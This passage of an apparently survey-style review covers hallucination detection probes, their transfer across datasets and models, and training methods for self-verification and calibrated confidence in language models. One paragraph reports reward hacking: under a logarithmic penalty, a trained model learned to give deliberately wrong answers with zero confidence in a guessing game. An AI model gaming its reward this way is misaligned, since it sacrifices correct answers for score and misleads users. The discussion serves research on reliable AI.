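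Probes have also transferred well between some sets of questions. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that detectors trained on three question-answering benchmarks and tested on a fourth had an average AUROC only 1.9 to 4.6 points lower than when they were trained on the fourth. The drop was smallest for a detector that also used the probabilities of the new answers' meanings, which don't depend on the detector's training data.

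*When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) tests a larger shift, from general questions to biomedical ones. Its detector analyses the model's representation of an answer relative to that of the question. Without any biomedical training examples, it scored more than 10 AUROC points higher on all four models than the strongest probe that used only the answer. Both studies cover only question answering, so the form of the task and the type of error change much less than they would between writing a biography and writing a program.

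A small number of new labels can also repair a probe. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) measures the difference between the average activations of wrong and right answers, δ, in several data sets, and compares the directions of these differences:

$$|\cos(\delta_A,\delta_B)| = \frac{|\delta_A\cdot\delta_B|}{\lVert\delta_A\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means errors shift the activations along the same line in both data sets, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. The values between data sets were close to 0, which would explain why a probe fitted on one often fails on another. But simple probes fitted on 500 labelled examples from the new data set had an average AUROC above 0.70, so each data set still contained a usable signal.

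The directions might differ because the data sets contain different kinds of hallucination, or because of details such as prompt wording. Within a single data set, the directions were largely the same, which fits either explanation, since both the errors and the prompts tend to be similar. Data sets can also contain clues unrelated to the model's state. Before Volodichev and colleagues filtered HaluBench, a simple word-based classifier given only the answers, without the questions or documents, scored 0.84.

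### Another model's text and another model's activations

Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on text by other models as on text by the model they were trained on. In this test, the original model processed the other models' text, and the probes used the original model's activations. The result is therefore compatible with evidence that probes don't transfer between models, which comes from applying a probe to the activations of a model it wasn't trained on.

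The first arrangement worked well for Volodichev and colleagues, who trained probes on small Qwen3 models that read existing answers. For the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.87 on three benchmarks. When the researchers asked the same model whether the answers contained hallucinations, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.50.

The second arrangement fails because a hidden state has no standard layout. The 500th number in one model's state has no particular relation to the 500th number in another's, just as row 500 in two unrelated spreadsheets needn't describe the same thing. Suppose two models had exactly the same information but arranged it differently, so that the second model's state was the first one's rotated by a matrix Q:

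$$h_2 = Q\,h_1 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad w\cdot h_1 = (Qw)\cdot h_2$$

A probe with weights w works on the first model, but the second needs weights Qw. For example, if w is (1, 0) and h₁ is (3, 1), the probe's score is 3. If the second model stores the same two numbers in reverse order, the score is 1 because the probe reads the wrong number.

In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this failure on eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. They trained detectors on two families and tested them on the third, using four question-answering benchmarks and one each for maths, code and software tool calls. Four existing detectors that learn from a model's internal activity had average AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52. In a smaller test, similar detectors failed to transfer even between three models whose hidden states had the same length.

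Deng and colleagues then kept the model fixed and changed the benchmark instead, to check whether the detectors were simply poor. They trained the detectors on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh, getting average scores of 0.64 to 0.68. Changing the model therefore seems to have hurt performance more than changing the task, although the two experiments also used different training data.

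Their own method, CHORD, relies partly on relations between parts of the hidden state, such as how far apart they are. In the simplified case above, rotation changes every coordinate but no distances. Real models differ by more than a rotation, but relations still carried over better than raw activations. CHORD's training also simulates transfer by treating one of the known models as new. CHORD averaged 0.80 on unseen families, compared with 0.72 for the best method that needed no training. Its advantage was smallest on code, at 0.73 against 0.69.

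### From facts and text to code

Deng and colleagues' benchmark test is one of the few that moves a detector from mostly factual questions to programs. They describe code as the most fragile case and suggest that its correctness depends more on what happens when the program runs. Methods that need no training had less trouble with the move. Semantic entropy, one such method, averaged 0.71 on trivia and 0.66 on code across the eight models.

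There is also some evidence of transfer from code to ordinary language. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) found that a probe trained only on code showed some signs of recognising errors in ordinary language after they rescaled its probabilities. The probe's ranking of which outputs are more likely to be wrong may therefore carry over, even if its probabilities need adjusting.

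None of these studies fits a check separately on programs the model wrote, text based on a supplied document, and factual claims from memory, then tests each version in the other two domains. Vaddi and Vaddi's code task used functions the model had not written, Cherif included no code, and Campos and colleagues included only code. The studies also don't compare the results of a single prompt for a written verdict across all three domains with equal shares of wrong outputs. Without equal shares, a difference in precision could come from the number of errors alone. The largest model in these transfer tests had 70 billion parameters, so it is also unknown how well self-checks by the leading commercial models transfer.

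## Can training make self-checks more reliable?

Most of the checks described so far read a signal from the model without changing it. A developer can also train the model to judge its own output better. What the model learns depends on whether the training rewards agreement with its own opinion, agreement with a known result, or confidence that matches how often it is right.

### Training on the model's own judgement

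In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a model's assessments of its own answers as the training signal. They tested this on LLaMA 7B and Llama 2 7B, two open models from 2023, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

The model writes several answers to each request. For a biography, GPT-3.5 splits every answer into atomic claims and turns each claim into a question. In Self-Eval, the model gives P(True) for each claim, the probability it assigns to the claim being true, and the average is the answer's score. The top-scoring answers are labeled "preferred" and the rest "dispreferred". If three of ten answers are preferred, matching each with the seven dispreferred answers gives up to 21 pairs.

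Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises this loss over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_{\text{preferred}} - \log \rho_{\text{other}})\big)$$

For each answer, ρ is the probability that the model being trained, π, gives it, divided by the probability that the original model gives it. The function σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far π may move from the original model. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other, whether or not the preferred answer is true.

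Training can therefore strengthen errors that the model rates as likely to be true. Suppose seven of ten biographies give the wrong birthplace with a P(True) of 0.9, and three give the right one with a P(True) of 0.4. If the biographies are otherwise alike, training makes the right birthplace rarer. If all ten contain the error, the ranking depends on other claims and provides no signal to remove the error.

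Because the models were overconfident, Zhang, Peng and colleagues added a calibration step before the preference training. The model answered about 82,000 questions based on Wikipedia and BIG-bench, a collection of language tests, several times each. A classifier compared the answers with known ones, and the model learned to call the matching answers true and the rest false. If r₊ is the correct verdict and r₋ the incorrect one, the loss is

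$$-\log\sigma\big(\log\pi(r_+)-\log\pi(r_-)\big) = -\log\frac{\pi(r_+)}{\pi(r_+)+\pi(r_-)}$$

For a right answer, this is −log P(True), which is 0.22 when P(True) is 0.8 and 1.20 when it is 0.3. This step relies on known answers, although the paper describes the whole method as needing no external knowledge.

The table shows the results for Llama 2.

| Training | TruthfulQA: true answers | Biographies: right facts | Biographies: wrong facts | FActScore |
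|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5 |
| Own judgement | 44.5% | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7 |
| Own judgement after calibration | 55.1% | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5 |

Without the calibration step, training made the TruthfulQA answers less truthful, perhaps because models tend to be confident about the misconceptions the benchmark tests. The model also gave fewer uninformative answers, which can count as true, and this may explain part of the drop. With calibration, both scores rose, but the biographies became longer and contained more wrong facts than before.

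The better judgement carried over to some new questions. On five multiple-choice tests, the calibration step made the model better at telling the right option from a random wrong one. The AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.60 on medical exam questions and from 0.80 to 0.85 on common-sense questions.

Later work shows that training a model on its own solutions can make it less accurate, but that filtering them first can help. In *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026), a model trained repeatedly on its own solutions to school maths problems. Without filtering, its accuracy on the harder MATH-500 test fell from 45.5% to 41.4%. When it trained only on solutions whose reasoning passed a set of checks, its accuracy rose to 51.2% instead.

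*Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains models to verify factual answers and to decline when the check fails. One version cut Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers from 44.0% to 24.0% of questions, but its right answers fell from 44.0% to 35.2%. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, the net score rises from 0 to about 11 per 100 questions. Under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalise wrong answers, the trained model would score lower.

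### Rewarding tests as well as code

External results can correct a mistaken judgment that the model would otherwise reinforce. In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied this to code using reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In each attempt, it writes a program and tests, runs the tests and revises the program. The training set had 11,151 competition problems, each with official tests and a reference solution.

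The first program earns five points times the share of official tests it passes. Each later program earns only its improvement over the one before. A set of tests earns the share that the reference solution passes, which penalises wrong expected outputs. The credit for step k is then

$$R_k = \begin{cases} r_k & \text{if step } k \text{ writes a program} \\ r_k + R_{k+1} & \text{if step } k \text{ writes tests} \end{cases}$$

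where r_k is the step's own reward. Suppose the first program passes 40% of the official tests and earns 2 points. The model then writes four tests, three of them correct, for 0.75 points. The revised program passes 80%, an improvement worth 2 points. The tests share the credit for that improvement, so they get 2.75 points in total, while each program gets 2. The whole attempt also earns a reward for the final program and for correct formatting.

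A program gets no credit for the tests written after it. Otherwise, the model could earn points by writing trivial code that is easy to test. But a trivial test still earns full marks if its expected output is right. Only the credit a test gets when the next program improves encourages the model to write tests that expose bugs.

During training, the share of correct tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. The system also used the reference solution to filter out wrong tests before running the rest. In ordinary use there is no reference solution, so the model has to rely on its unfiltered tests. GPT-4o's tests were about as accurate in an earlier experiment, but they still led it to break correct programs. ReVeal largely avoided this, and on LiveCodeBench its revisions fixed 10.6% of the wrong programs and broke 0.2% of the right ones.

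The best ReVeal model solved 42.4% of the problems, compared with 29.6% for the model it started from and 36.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The ReVeal model's first programs were right 36.9% of the time, so nearly all of its advantage over ordinary training came from testing and revising. But the model with ordinary training couldn't run code, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from learning to write better tests. In a separate comparison on another base model, a model trained with the step-by-step rewards solved 38.0%, only half a percentage point more than one rewarded for the final program alone.

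### Rewarding correct verdicts

Maths problems with known answers allow a simpler reward, because a program can compare the model's verdict with the truth. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, trained models to solve problems and to judge their own recent solutions. A flat reward for correct verdicts worked poorly, because the solutions improved during training and the model increasingly saw right ones. They therefore adjusted the reward to the mix of solutions:

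$$\hat r = \begin{cases} 2G_i/G & \text{for accepting a right solution} \\ 2G_c/G & \text{for rejecting a wrong solution} \\ 0 & \text{for a wrong verdict} \end{cases}$$

When six of eight solutions to a problem are correct, the model earns 0.5 points for accepting a correct solution and 1.5 for rejecting an incorrect one. It earns 3 points in total if it accepts all eight or rejects all eight, and 6 if it judges every solution correctly.

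After training, a 7-billion-parameter model judged its own MATH500 solutions with 87.2% accuracy, up from 73.2% and slightly above GPT-4o's 85.2%. But the model solved 83.6% of the problems, so a checker that accepted every solution would have scored almost as well, at about 84%. The reported accuracy and F1 imply that the trained model rejected only about 22 of roughly 82 wrong solutions. GPT-4o's figures imply that it was hardly any better at rejecting them.

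Weak verdicts can still help if they only adjust a vote. Zhang, Xu and colleagues gave each of 16 solutions one vote plus a small bonus based on the model's probability of "Yes". This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems from 52.0% to 57.7%. It raised the larger model's accuracy on the same problems from 23.7% to 26.7%, but lowered it on the 2025 problems from 21.7% to 19.0%. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, untrained small models made their votes worse, although there the checker could overrule the majority outright.

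Learning to solve problems doesn't reliably teach a model to judge solutions. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models either to solve maths problems or only to judge their own solutions, half of which were correct. The table shows how accurately the models judged another model's solutions.

| Model size (parameters) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
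|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

For the largest model, training to solve problems helped almost as much as training to judge, so the difference may disappear in bigger models. Models trained only to judge also became about as good at solving problems as those trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter solutions.

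### Rewarding honest confidence

A yes-or-no reward treats a lucky guess and a well-founded verdict alike. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer, discuss what might be wrong with it and state a confidence. They then added a Brier-score penalty to the reward for correctness:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% confidence and −0.09 at 30%. A right answer scores 0.99 at 90% and 0.51 at 30%, so a model that always states low confidence scores lower on the answers it gets right.

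If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. For example, if p is 0.3, stating 90% confidence gives an average reward of −0.27, while stating 30% gives 0.09. When q equals p, the average reward is p², so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Other scoring rules can break this second property. A logarithmic penalty also rewards honest confidence, but it is so harsh that a model with less than about a 65% chance of being right would score better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. In a guessing game designed to test this, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty learned to give such answers almost every time. The model didn't do this on ordinary questions, where accuracy was only slightly lower than with the Brier score. But in *On the effectiveness of reward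 functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), a small model's accuracy on hard maths problems fell to zero under a logarithmic loss.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The new reward cut expected calibration error to 0.03, from 0.37 when only correctness was rewarded, while accuracy fell only from 63.0% to 62.1%. On six data sets not used in training, calibration error averaged 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only reward and 0.40 before training. AUROC on those sets was 0.68, compared with 0.50 for the correctness-only reward. Asking the correctness-only model to discuss its uncertainty lowered its calibration error only from 0.46 to 0.39, so most of the gain came from the new reward.

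One question not used in training asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018. Both trained models invented a winner, but the model trained with the Brier penalty reported 25% confidence in its answer and the other reported 100%.

The results behind this average differ widely between data sets. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, the model with the Brier penalty got 12% right and had a calibration error of 0.34. On a common-sense test, it got 91% right and had an error of 0.30. That second error must come mostly from too little confidence. The model seems to have only partly adjusted its confidence to how hard each set was.

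Results since then have been mixed:

- In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a similar reward left Qwen3-14B's average confidence at 0.91 to 0.93 throughout training on trivia, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The researchers had done little tuning, so this shows only that the method doesn't always work easily.
- *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) first trains on examples of suitable confidence. On untrained data sets, this cut calibration error from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding reinforcement learning gave the best overall results.
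- *CalibraRL* (2026), which also rewards a model for declining to answer when it is unsure, reports some transfer between sets of factual questions.

### From maths and code to facts

No 2026 study appears to have trained a model to check its own code or maths and then tested how well it checks factual claims. Chen, Wang and colleagues leave other domains as an open question, and ReVeal's tests cover only code. *FABSVer* (2026) also trains a model to solve problems and verify its solutions, again in maths.

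The closest evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who also trained models on maths problems and tested their stated confidence on factual questions. The table compares these models with the one trained on HotpotQA. In the "worked examples" version, the model first learned from 500 solutions with discussions of their uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model.

| Training | TriviaQA: AUROC | TriviaQA: calibration error | SimpleQA: AUROC | SimpleQA: calibration error |
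|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Maths, correctness only | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Maths, with confidence | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Maths, with confidence and worked examples | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, with confidence | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.34 |

Training on maths with the confidence reward helped a good deal on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, it made the model less overconfident overall, but its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. With the worked examples, the maths-trained model came close to the one trained on HotpotQA. But it answered fewer questions correctly when it had not been trained on them, partly because it sometimes worked out the right answer and then entered an unrelated number. Adding an instruction not to do this recovered most of the loss.

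The difference between the two factual tests may come from how much related knowledge the model has to check its answers against. A model can reread the steps of a maths solution for doubtful assumptions, but a name recalled from memory has no steps to reread. A habit of looking for weak steps would help there only if the model also knew related facts, which is more likely for common trivia than for the obscure facts in SimpleQA.
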